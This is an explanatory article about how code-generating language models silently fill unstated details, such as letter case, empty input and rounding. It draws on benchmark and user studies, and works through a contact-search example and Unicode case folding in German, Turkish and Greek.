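# Case-sensitivity and other silent default choices in AI-generated code

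## What a silent default is, and why a wrong program can look right

A code-generating language model turns a request in ordinary language into a program. The request seldom covers everything the program has to do, so the model fills the gaps, usually without telling the user. The user gets code that runs but may not behave as they intended. Human programmers face the same problem when they work from incomplete instructions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between an informal request and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap", and treats it as an old difficulty of software engineering that AI-generated code has greatly enlarged.

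### From request to program

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the code so far, and the software picks one. The probabilities come from training on existing text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes training Codex, an early OpenAI model of this kind, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub repositories. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model learns from such data what idiomatic code looks like. When a request leaves a detail unspecified, the most likely continuation is therefore something that programmers commonly write at that point. This is often a good guess, but it is based on what programmers do in general,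 which may differ from what the user wants.

Nothing in this procedure forces a pause to list the gaps. Some newer models do write out a plan before the code, and the plan may or may not mention them. The program, on the other hand, cannot leave a detail open. Take this request: *Given a list of orders, find a customer's average order value between two dates, and the date of their largest order.*

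| Detail | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|
| Letter case | Whether "anna" finds the orders of "Anna" |
| Empty input | What to return for a customer with no orders: zero, a blank value or an error |
| Ties | Which date to give when two orders are equally large |
| Rounding | Whether to round the average, and how (Python's built-in function rounds 2.5 to 2) |
| Time zone | Whether an order from New York at 11.30 p.m. on 31 March belongs to March or, by Universal Time, to April |
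| Range | Whether orders on the closing date count |

A program will do something when it processes a customer without orders, even if its writer never thought about that case. The resulting behaviour may be a crash.

Each row of the table is an *unstated detail*, a point of behaviour that the request leaves open and the program must settle. A *reading* is a behaviour that fits the words of the request, and a request with more than one reading is *underspecified*. The *intended program* is the one that behaves as the user wants. If the user has never thought about tied orders, for example, it is the program they would pick if asked. A *silent default* is a choice that the model makes on an unstated detail without telling the user, and it may well be the right choice.

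*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) formally defines an "implicit assumption", which is very close to a silent default. The prompt does not state the assumption, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but behave differently on some permitted input. In one example, the prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line answer returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair, and returns an empty list when no pair exists. Wu counts a fourth assumption, the choice of a method that trades memory for speed, though this will not normally change whether the answer is right. Across 180 tasks, Wu found between two and five assumptions in each program, with an average of 3.8. These tasks were assembled to be ambiguous, so the average should not be used as an estimate for everyday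 requests.

### Three kinds of failure

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked participants for a Python function that suggests meeting start times. The function had to respect "typical working hours", avoid existing events, and return an empty list on a day with no free slot. A program for this task can fail in three different ways.

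AI-generated code can make a wrong choice on an unstated detail. For example, the task description leaves open whether a meeting may begin at the minute another ends. A program that requires a gap between meetings suits some users but is wrong for a user who books them back to back.

A program can violate a stated requirement. For example, one that returns an error message on a full day contradicts the task under any reading of its wording.

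The code can also contain a plain error. If it adds 45 minutes to 09:30 and gets 09:75, the result is wrong for everybody.

A careful reader can find where code violates the request by comparing the two, and a coding error often causes a crash or an absurd output. A wrong default is detectable in neither way, because the code matches the request and works as written, so a reader can find it only by knowing what the user wanted.

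Some failures are hard to assign to one of the three kinds. A requirement to use "typical working hours", for example, does not specify the hours. A program that offers a slot at 3 a.m. breaches it, while one that assumes 8 to 6 instead of 9 to 5 has made a silent default choice. Onagh and Nayebi sort failures by the type of requirement that each test checks (ties, edge cases, unsupported assumptions and so on). Several of those classes could contain any of the three kinds of failure, so the paper's counts do not separate silent defaults from the other two.

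### How defaults compound

If a request leaves *m* details open and each has two possible answers, the request has 2 to the power *m* possible readings. The six details in the table above would give 64 readings, and ten would give 1,024. Details often have more than two possible answers.

Suppose a program contains *m* silent defaults, each right with probability *p* independently of the others. The chance that all *m* are right is then *p* to the power *m*.

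| Unstated details | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 81% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |

Treating the defaults as independent is a simplification. Code written for tidy data tends to ignore empty lists, stray spaces and missing dates together, and a user with tidy data will be content with all three omissions. This clustering raises the chance that every default is right at once. Without the assumption of independence, the individual probabilities give only a range for that chance. Ten defaults that are each right 95% of the time are all right in between 50% of cases (if no two mistakes ever coincide) and 95% (if the mistakes always coincide). At 90% each, the range is 0% to 90%.

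The values of 95% and 90% are also illustrations, and may be too high. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unspecified requirements by default 41.1% of the time. The study covered prompts for applications built on language models, so the figure does not apply directly to requests for code. It also found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or prompt. A default that was right can therefore become wrong when the model changes, even if the request stays the same.

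### Why the error hides

A wrong default shows only on inputs for which the possible readings of the request give different results. Suppose the user tests the order program on the only customer called Anna, typing the name as the database stores it. Anna has three orders of 20, 30 and 40 dollars, all placed around midday in the middle of March. All 64 readings return an average of 30 dollars and the same date, so the test tells the user nothing about any of the six details. The user is likely to choose an input like this because it is the sort of case they had in mind when writing the request. A user who thinks to test a tie has already noticed that the request doesn't say how to handle one.

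Surveys suggest that many people check no further than this. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' descriptions of how they check code mention running it to see that it produces no errors, 22.5% mention looking at the output, 19.4% reading the code, and 2.8% a test suite. Physics students in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) mostly glanced over the code to see whether it "looked right". Professionals are more careful, though only about 45% of those in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reported that they always check generated code before using it. All of these findings are self-reported, and even a diligent checker can miss a detail they never thought of.

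Onagh and Nayebi compared how well people thought such code worked with how well it actually worked. Their 72 participants had all taken coursework in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o on either the meeting task or a resource allocation task, wrote at least five tests, and confirmed that the code passed them before submitting it. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests. When participants started prompting right away, their code failed 21.5 of the 33 on average, and they overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Code from a group that first filled in a short template (goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, assumptions) failed 19.7. Another group also had to write down edge cases, tie-breaking rules and things the program must never do. Their code failed 11.4, and they underestimated their pass rate by 22 points.

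The hidden tests are based partly on what Onagh and Nayebi call "plausible domain rules", which the task descriptions never stated, so a participant could fail a test with a reasonable program. That is almost an advantage for studying silent defaults, since real users also leave wishes unstated, but it makes the raw failure counts a harsh measure of the code. The benefit of the long template is also less certain than the averages suggest. It was clear in the simple comparison of groups, but lost statistical significance in an adjusted model after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

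### Benchmarks, reference tests and pass@k

Much of the evidence on generated code comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems. Each benchmark includes *reference tests* for every problem, and a program that passes them counts as correct and as the intended program.

*HumanEval*, which Chen and colleagues published with Codex, is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

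*MBPP* (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), by Austin and colleagues, has 974 short tasks written by crowd workers, with three tests each. The prompts include the tests, which can settle details that the descriptions omit. Some descriptions were still vague. One asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean the unit squares or the squares of every size. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 tasks by hand, and on 100 tasks that appear in both versions the success rate rose from 63% to 79%. The editing also fixed odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so we don't know how much of the gain came from removing ambiguity. Frontier models now score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

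*LiveCodeBench*, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects programming contest problems and their dates, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The paper covers 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024, with about 17 tests for each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page now lists 1,055 items and marks the benchmark as not saturated. Jain and colleagues left out problems that accept several correct answers, and thousands of contestants had already tested the wording of the rest. Underspecified requests are therefore scarce by design, and a high score is weak evidence about how a model handles them.

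The usual score is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes the reference tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* programs for a problem, counting the *c* that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. They then average over the problems. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Extra samples help only if they differ, and on an unstated detail they may all make the same choice.

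### Missing information or poor wording

A request can fail because the user left something out, or because the user included everything but in words that the model handles badly. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Substance Beats Style*, using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw three to five example inputs with the correct outputs and wrote a description of the function. An OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, received the description and the function signature, but not the examples. The platform ran the resulting code on the examples, and the student could then revise the description or give up.

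A student asked to total a grocery bill with sales tax correctly described the multiplication, the sum and the tax, but the generated code failed. The expected answer in the first example was 15.44, while the exact result is 15.4401. The student added a sentence about shortening the number to two decimal places, and the next program passed. The other two examples, when calculated by hand, give the same result with or without rounding.

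To test the effect of the information in a prompt, experienced instructors listed the "clues" each task required, such as the rounding rule, and marked which ones each prompt contained. Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when every clue was present and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. Lucchetti and colleagues reran the final prompts on newer models. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 86% with every clue and 46% with at least one missing; for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, it was 57% and 16%. The stronger model seems to guess omitted details correctly more often, but its pass rate is still 40 points lower when clues are missing.

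To test the effect of wording, the researchers swapped technical terms in the prompts for near-synonyms and measured the change on three models. Replacing students' unconventional terms with standard ones brought no reliable gain. Some swaps in the other direction made results worse, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different data type in Python, or asking the function to "print" a value it should return. These swaps change the meaning of the request, so they are hardly stylistic.

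The result on wording is more reliable than the result on information, because the researchers changed only the wording of the prompts. The result on information compares prompts written by different students, and students who remember every clue may also write better prompts in other ways. The instructors also built their lists partly from what successful prompts contained, which biases the comparison towards the finding. Even so, the gap is large and appears on every model the researchers tried. The platform also told these students when an output was wrong, which is help that an ordinary user lacks.

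*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), however, examines 47 problems on which removing detail from the prompt consistently improved the code. In one group of cases, a stated limit, such as the maximum input size, had led the model to use a buggy optimised method. Without the limit, the model wrote a simpler program that worked. Removing the limit in those cases fixed coding errors and did not leave the model to guess what the user wanted the program to return.

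## Upper and lower case in a name search

Letter case is one of the easiest unstated details to study, because the problem fits into a few lines of code. Suppose a user has the contacts Anna Berg, ANNA LIND, anna kovacs, Susanna Holm and Joanna Reed, and asks a model for a program to "find the contacts that match anna".

### One request, four programs

The request leaves at least two details open. It does not specify whether the search should be case-sensitive, treating "A" and "a" as different characters. It also does not specify whether "anna" must be a whole word or can be part of a longer one, such as "Susanna". Together, these choices give four readings, each of which takes one line of Python.

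```python
contacts = ["Anna Berg", "ANNA LIND", "anna kovacs",
            "Susanna Holm", "Joanna Reed"]
query = "anna"

# Case-sensitive substring
[name for name in contacts if query in name]

# Case-insensitive substring
[name for name in contacts if query.lower() in name.lower()]

# Case-insensitive whole word
[name for name in contacts if query.lower() in name.lower().split()]

# Case-sensitive whole word
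[name for name in contacts if query in name.split()]
```

A substring is any unbroken run of characters inside a text. The method `lower()` returns a lower-case copy of a text, and `split()` cuts a text into words at the spaces. All four programs run without errors and return the following results.

| Reading | Contacts found for "anna" | Number for "anna" | Number for "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-sensitive substring | anna kovacs, Susanna Holm, Joanna Reed | 3 | 1 |
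| Case-insensitive substring | All five | 5 | 5 |
| Case-insensitive whole word | Anna Berg, ANNA LIND, anna kovacs | 3 | 3 |
| Case-sensitive whole word | anna kovacs | 1 | 1 |

A user who wants everybody called Anna needs the case-insensitive whole-word search. The case-sensitive substring search also returns three contacts, so a user who remembers having three Annas and checks only the number of results won't notice the mistake. Only anna kovacs appears in both lists. The substring search misses the other two Annas and includes two people with other names.

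A user who reads the list would spot this error, because Susanna Holm plainly does not belong there. The error in the case-sensitive whole-word search is harder to catch. Its only result is correct, so the user has to notice that somebody is missing, which is difficult in an address book of several thousand names.

Judging by the last column, searching for "anna" and then "Anna" is a better check than counting results. A search that ignores case must return the same contacts both times. The case-sensitive substring search returns three contacts for "anna" and one for "Anna". The case-sensitive whole-word search returns one contact each time, but a different one (anna kovacs, then Anna Berg), so here too the user has to compare the names.

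Some evidence suggests that people who type "anna" don't mean to exclude "Anna". *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) reports that most queries in the development set of MS MARCO, a collection of search queries that researchers use to test search systems, are in lower case. This evidence is indirect, because people who prepare such collections may convert the text to lower case, and it concerns web searches, not name searches. A user looking for an exact account name or product code may well want case to count.

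### What Python and JavaScript do by default

In the code above, the case-sensitive substring search is the shortest. Python's `in` compares characters exactly, so `"anna" in "Anna Berg"` is false. The equality test `==` is also case-sensitive. JavaScript's closest equivalent to `in` is `name.includes("anna")`. The *String.prototype.includes()* page on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, describes the method as performing "a case-sensitive search".

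In both languages, a programmer has to add a step to make a search ignore case. djangocas.dev's *Python unicode string to lower case and caseless match* quotes the Python documentation, which says the output of a separate method, `casefold()`, "may be used for caseless matching". Without this step, the search is case-sensitive, whether or not the programmer thought about case. Some databases ignore case by default, and file systems also differ in how they treat it.

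Human programmers also have to correct this sort of detail. In November 2024, Lowe (2024) submitted a change titled *fix case sensitivity when checking username for addition/removal* to a project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation. The change shows that an ordinary username check can go into use with the wrong case rule, though one example can't establish how common such mistakes are.

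### lower() and casefold()

A user who spots the problem might add "ignore case" to the request. That is enough for the five contacts above, but for names in other languages it leaves further choices unspecified, starting with how the program removes differences in case.

A German street name may be spelled "Straße" in one record and "STRASSE" in another. These are the same word, because German capitals traditionally replace ß with SS. The method `lower()` turns them into "straße" and "strasse", which do not match, while `casefold()` turns both into "strasse".

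This second operation is *case folding*, which converts text to a common form so that a comparison ignores letter case. The folded text is meant for comparison, not display, and it isn't always lower case. For example, a GitHub Gist on the two methods shows Python folding Cherokee text to capitals.

Converting everything to upper case can still miss matches. It works for "Straße" and "STRASSE", but not for "straße" and "STRAẞE", which has the German capital ẞ, because Python changes the small ß to SS and leaves the capital unchanged. mathspp's *how to work with case insensitive strings* lists ẞ among several characters that change when converted to lower case and back, and recommends `casefold()`.

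Folding has a cost of its own, because ß and ss are not interchangeable in German. "Maße" means measurements and "Masse" means mass, but `casefold()` makes them identical. MrSupertash (2020), a user of Python's issue tracker, objected to the documentation's claim that ß is "equivalent" to ss, on the ground that modern German spelling gives them separate uses. Peterson (2020), a Python developer, replied that the Unicode standard defines correct case folding, and that it folds ß to ss. (Unicode is the international system that assigns a number, or code point, to each character.)

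Peterson was right about what the method should do, but the objection was about German spelling. Someone searching for Mr Weiß may be glad to find him under "Weiss" as well, but a program that merges duplicate customers could combine two families if it treats the spellings as the same name. A programmer asked only to ignore case can't tell which of these matters.

The order of the steps can also change the result. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) includes two functions that count how often one text occurs in another, ignoring case. One converts the whole text to lower case before counting, and the other converts each piece as it reaches it. A language model looking for inputs on which they differ first wrote that this "should make no difference", and its first test inputs, all ordinary English letters, gave equal counts. But on the Greek string ΣΣΣΣ, the functions return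 3 and 1.

This happens because Greek has two small forms of the letter sigma, σ inside a word and ς at the end, and `lower()` follows this rule. In a search for ΣΣ in ΣΣΣΣ, the search term becomes "σς" and the whole string becomes "σσσς", which contains "σς" once. If the program instead lowercases each pair of adjacent letters separately, `lower()` treats every pair as a complete word and returns "σς", so the program finds three matches. Case folding avoids the discrepancy by turning both small forms into σ.

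### The Turkish i and other choices

Turkish has two letters where English has one i. The dotted letter is i in lower case and İ in upper case, and the dotless letter is ı in lower case and I in upper case. Lower-casing "I" therefore gives "i" in English but "ı" in Turkish.

Python applies the general Unicode rule to all text, whatever its language. The Turkish first name Işıl shows the consequences.

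| Spelling in the contact list | Result of `casefold()` |
|---|---|
| ışıl | ışıl |
| Işıl | işıl |
| IŞIL | işil |

No two of these three spellings of one name match after folding, and `lower()` gives the same three results. A contact search written with either method would look case-insensitive in tests on English names, but a search for "ışıl" would miss the other two entries.

A programmer can repair this by replacing İ with i and I with ı before folding. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), which examines Turkish multiple-choice questions, detects negatively worded questions with a rule that needed to handle the dotted and dotless letters explicitly when converting text to lower case. But the repair breaks English names. "IRIS" becomes "ırıs", and a search for "iris" no longer finds it. No single rule for the letter I is right for every name in an address book with both Turkish and English names.

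Accented letters raise a related problem. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. The é in "André" can be a single code point, or a plain e followed by a code point for the accent. The two look alike on the screen, but Python's `==` treats them as different, even after case folding. The program first has to *normalise* the text, or convert it to one standard representation. Whether "andre" without an accent should also find "André" is a separate question.

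Unicode also defines a looser equivalence, called compatibility equivalence, between characters that differ mainly in form, such as ordinary Latin letters and the wide ones in some Japanese text. In *Further improve casefold documentation*, a contributor to Python's issue tracker proposed that most case-insensitive comparisons should match such characters too, and supplied a function that normalises the text, folds it, normalises it again, and repeats the last two steps. Few people who ask a program to ignore case are likely to expect it to match these characters.

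"Ignore case" leaves at least four choices open: whether ß equals ss, which language's rule applies to the letter i, whether different encodings of é match, and whether wide letters match ordinary ones. With two options for each, there are 16 possible programs. On a list of plain English names, only the choice about the letter i makes a difference. The eight programs that use the general Unicode rule all return the same contacts, while the eight that use the Turkish rule can miss a name written with a capital I. Python's built-in methods use the general rule, so a user with a list of plain English names can usually ignore these choices.

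### A test with Turkish usernames

Few published measurements exist of how generated code handles letter case. One comes from *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs over many steps. Its 300 tasks are in ten languages, and most were written by programmers who are native speakers. The tasks deliberately omit local knowledge that a programmer in the relevant country would take for granted, and the tests check whether the code respects it.

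In one task, the agent has to find duplicate registrations in a Turkish customer database. To pass, the program must normalise the usernames, handle the two Turkish letters and then fold the case. Kim and colleagues note that Python's `lower()` and `casefold()` do not apply the Turkish rule by themselves. They ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google five times each on every task, and rated a task "hard" if fewer than a third of the 30 attempts passed. The username task was rated hard, so at most nine attempts passed.

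The three best models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) did better on the Turkish tasks than they did overall, passing between 66.7% and 69.3% of attempts. But they did worst on the text handling category, passing between 53.3% and 55.6%. This category includes the username task and 17 others, on subjects such as document search and login names.

Kim and colleagues suggest that text handling is hard because the standard tools get local rules wrong, so the model has to supply the missing knowledge itself. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the username task, where the obvious method runs without an error and gives the wrong answer. Understanding the instructions seems to matter less, since translating them into English changed pass rates by at most seven percentage points in an experiment with three other languages.

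Normalising text is useful when comparing names, but another task in the benchmark shows why a model can't normalise everything. The task is to fit Japanese log messages on a screen 40 columns wide. Some Japanese characters have variants that look identical but have different code points. Normalising would replace the rarer variant with the common one, which is an error here because the user only wanted the text reformatted.

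The username result should be read cautiously because it comes from a single task, and an attempt may have failed for reasons unrelated to letter case. The benchmark's creators also chose task writers partly for their ability to write problems that are hard for language models. Their employer, LILT (2026), offers to build custom evaluations and invites enquiries about the full dataset, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such problems exist. Most importantly for the name search, the test shows that models often fail to apply a special rule for Turkish, but it does not measure how often they write a case-sensitive search when somebody asks for contacts that match "anna".

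### How a model may arrive at a default

Several things could push a model towards one case rule or another. How much each influence contributes to choices about letter case is conjecture.

The first possible explanation is how often each kind of comparison appears in the training code. If most programs that look up a name use a plain, case-sensitive comparison, a model will tend to write one. But programmers who build a search box for a website often convert both sides to lower case, and the training code includes that pattern too. A model could therefore write a case-insensitive search when the request mentions "contacts" and a case-sensitive one when it mentions "a list of strings". The training code also contains uncorrected mistakes, including some in username checks.

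The behaviour of the shortest call may also matter. `query in name` is common because it is short and correct for many purposes, so this influence is hard to separate from that of frequency. Its one distinct consequence is that if a model specifies nothing about case, the programming language's default applies, and the same omission can have the opposite effect in a database that ignores case.

Examples in the prompt should strongly influence the code when they rule out a reading. "For instance, anna should find Anna Berg" excludes both case-sensitive readings, though it doesn't settle whether Susanna Holm belongs in the results. An example in which "anna" finds "anna kovacs" fits all four readings, and may even encourage the wrong one because every letter is in lower case.

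Surrounding code could have a similar effect. If the file already contains a function called `normalize_name` that every other search uses, a model continuing the file may well call it too. If the neighbouring searches all use plain `in`, the model may copy that instead, including any mistake. An experiment could test this by changing only the neighbouring code and counting how many of the resulting programs ignore case.

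There is better evidence that defaults are often stable. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models frequently chose the same wrong reading each time they received the same request. So models do not always choose at random when a detail is missing, but this result is compatible with all of the influences above.

### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

*What Prompts Don't Say*, by Yang and colleagues, measures such defaults more broadly. In its three main tasks, models explain a piece of code, give travel advice or write product descriptions; none requires them to write code. For each task the researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements, such as starting with a summary, warning about the weather or mentioning the warranty. They took these from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and errors in earlier outputs, and kept those that at least one of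 three human annotators considered important.

Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements, rotating through the list so that every requirement appeared equally often. Python scripts or a language model checked each output against all 20. A human reviewer examined 1,095 of these judgments and agreed with 95.6% on average.

The study's main result is that models "guess" 41.1% of unstated requirements, counting a requirement as guessed only if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it. A model that included a required weather warning in nine out of ten answers would not count. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

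Models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in certain situations, such as a visa reminder for a foreign trip. Yang and colleagues think developers have probably built in the format requirements during post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers), but they did not test this. Many unstated details in code also matter only for certain inputs, which suggests that models may miss them too, although a missing visa reminder and a missing call to `lower()` may have quite different causes.

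Changing the prompt also changed the defaults. When a requirement was absent, the share of outputs that met it varied across prompts with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. After the researchers removed stated requirements that conflicted with each other, the spread fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. A model's default on one detail can therefore depend on what else the prompt says. If the same holds for code, adding a sentence about sorting the contacts could change how the program treats letter case, although nobody has shown this for the name search.

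Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the proportion for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. These models are now old, but checks on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on tasks about health advice and lesson plans, gave similar overall results.

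Models usually follow a stated requirement. They met 98.7% of requirements when each appeared on its own. With 19 in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Adding one sentence about letter case therefore has little downside, but a user who tries to specify every detail may find that the model neglects some of them.

The study does include one coding task, in a separate test of methods for improving prompts. An agent built websites from a prompt with 25 rules about programming style and tools, and its code followed 44.1% of them on average. The best revised prompt raised this to 53.5%. The original prompt stated all 25 rules, so the 44.1% measures how well the agent followed instructions and is weak evidence about its defaults.

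Yang and colleagues also estimate how many outputs somebody has to inspect before discovering an unstated requirement. Let *r* be the chance that the requirement is relevant to a given example, *v* the chance that the model then violates it, and *d* the chance that the person notices. To discover it with probability *s*, the person needs about

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × d)

examples. If a requirement matters in 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of those, and the person always notices, a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 examples.

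The same formula applies to searches with a finished program. Suppose one search in five loses a contact because of letter case. The program makes this mistake every time, so *v* is 1. If the user notices a missing contact only one time in ten, the product is 0.02, and the user needs 149 searches for a 95% chance of discovering the problem. These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Someone who always types names exactly as they appear in the address book will never discover the problem, while a colleague who types everything in lower case may run into it on the first day.

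## A model asked to list its own assumptions

Asking the model what it assumed and comparing its answer with what the user wants might reveal a silent default sooner than waiting for a symptom such as a missing contact. This works only if the list includes the assumptions that matter and the code follows the list. In earlier studies, researchers instead looked for wrong assumptions by reading programs that had already failed.

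### Two bug studies from 2024

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 faulty Python programs into ten categories. Three early models, Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, wrote the programs for tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real open-source projects. Two researchers labelled each program independently, and a third settled their disagreements. One category, "Non-Prompted Consideration", covers code that fails because it adds something nobody asked for.

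In the study's main example, Codex was asked for a function that returns a program's command-line flags (options such as `--help`) as one space-separated string. Codex collected the flags and then sorted them, and the researchers count the sorting as the bug. The request does not specify an order, but any solution has to return the flags in some order. Sorting them was therefore a silent default, and keeping them in their original order would have been one too.

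The category accounts for 8.15% of all labels, and for 11.76% of those given to Codex, the strongest of the three models. Since many programs received more than one label, this works out to about 40 of the 333 programs, or 12%.

These figures do not measure how many bugs came from silent defaults, because code can also get an unstated detail wrong by leaving something out. In one task, Codex had to check whether a host name refers to the user's own computer. It accepted three standard names, while the reference solution also accepted the computer's network name, which the request never mentioned. Tambon and colleagues put this under "Missing Corner Case", a category with 15.27% of the labels. They also excluded functions that depend on the rest of a project, partly because their descriptions often lack necessary information. This exclusion probably removed many of the requests that left the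 most unstated.

The researchers then surveyed 34 people who work with code-generating models. Respondents rated most of the categories as easy to diagnose. The exceptions were misread requests, missing corner cases and unrequested additions, which are also the categories most likely to contain silent defaults.

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of such failures in code that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, wrote for 2,268 Python and Java problems. One problem was to check whether two words "have the same characters". The generated program compared how often each character occurs, so it did not match "tea" with "teat", although the intended program compares only which characters occur. When GPT-4 rephrased the request as "same set of unique characters", the new code passed every test.

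Misleading wording of this kind makes up 56.19% of the causes the researchers identified. They meant their paraphrases to preserve the meaning of each request, but this one removes a reading that the original allowed. It therefore gave the model new information, and whoever chose the phrase had to know which reading was intended. The example fits the finding by Lucchetti and colleagues that missing information does more damage than unusual wording.

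The study also tested whether GPT-4 could explain the failures. On cases of misleading wording, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The score rose to 0.93 when GPT-4 also received definitions of the possible causes and some analysis tools. But GPT-4 had the details of a failed test, which a user with a silent default usually doesn't have.

### Listing assumptions without a failed test

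In *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?* (2025), Jahan and Wang asked a model for its assumptions without showing it any failure. For each of the 164 HumanEval problems, they asked it for up to three further pieces of information that would help it write a more precise program, and for its current assumption about each. In a separate step, they asked it for the program and ran the reference tests, which 147 programs passed and 17 failed. They then compared the defects in the 17 failed programs with the 51 assumptions listed for the same problems.

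The paper is inconsistent about which model it used. The abstract names GPT-4o, but the method section names GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, and gives a version dated July 2024. The exact version makes the smaller model more likely.

| What went wrong | Programs | HumanEval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model listed a wrong assumption | 4 | 86, 130, 134, 145 |
| The code made a wrong assumption that was not on the list | 3 | 93, 101, 163 |
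| The model listed a correct assumption, but the code broke it | 5 | 32, 55, 108, 140, 160 |
| Other coding errors | 5 | 65, 83, 118, 135, 154 |

In task 145, the model's list included the wrong assumption. The task asks for whole numbers sorted by the sum of their digits, and the model assumed that minus signs do not count. The digits of −12 then add up to 3, but they add up to 1 if the sign belongs to the first digit. In task 163, the wrong assumption was missing from the list. The task asks for the even digits between two numbers, and the program did not limit its results to single digits. Given 10 and 14, it would return 10, 12 and 14, none of which is a digit.

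In Task 108, the program has to count the numbers whose digits add up to more than zero, treating the first digit of a negative number as negative. The model correctly listed this rule as an assumption, but its code broke the rule by treating the minus sign as a separate −1. For −21, the rule gives −2 + 1 = −1, so the number should not count. The code calculates −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 and counts it.

Jahan and Wang report that 53% of the failures (9 of 17) relate directly to the listed assumptions. Four of these programs had a wrong assumption on the list, and five violated a correct one. Adding the three programs with an unlisted wrong assumption gives 12 of 17, or 71%.

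The 71% overstates the share of failures caused by missing information, because in five of those 12 cases the model had the right idea but wrote the wrong code. Only the other seven programs, or 41%, failed because of a wrong assumption. A user who read the lists and knew exactly what they wanted could have caught four, or 24%. Catching the five programs that broke a correct assumption would also require checking the code against the list. Jahan and Wang suggest having the same model or another one do this check, but they did not test the idea.

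The order of the lists may be useful to a user with little time, who could start at the top. In all nine cases related to a listed assumption, that assumption came first or second. If the three items were in random order, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

### Letter case in the lists

The model listed an assumption about letter case for four of the 17 failed tasks (86, 93, 118 and 154), and none of those assumptions caused the failure. But Jahan and Wang shorten each problem to a line or two, and the full prompt changes the interpretation for two of these tasks.

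Jahan and Wang summarize task 86 as writing a function that "takes a string and returns an ordered version of it". The model assumed that punctuation stays in place, that sorting is case-sensitive and that spacing does not change. Jahan and Wang attribute the failure to the first assumption. But the full prompt, in a copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, specifies that the characters of each word should be in "ascending order based on ascii value". ASCII is a standard numbering of characters that puts the exclamation mark before capital letters and capitals before small letters, so the prompt specifies how to sort both punctuation and case.

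It also includes an example. In the version of the task that the software company MacPaw publishes for the programming language Swift, "Hello World!!!" becomes "Hello !!!Wdlor". The second word alone distinguishes between three possible rules.

| Rule | Result for "World!!!" |
|---|---|
| ASCII order, as the prompt requires | !!!Wdlor |
| Punctuation stays in place, as the model assumed | Wdlor!!! |
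| Punctuation first, then letters sorted without regard to case | !!!dlorW |

The model's assumption about punctuation contradicts the prompt, so the model violated a requirement rather than choosing a wrong default. Its assumption about case is correct but only repeats what the prompt specifies.

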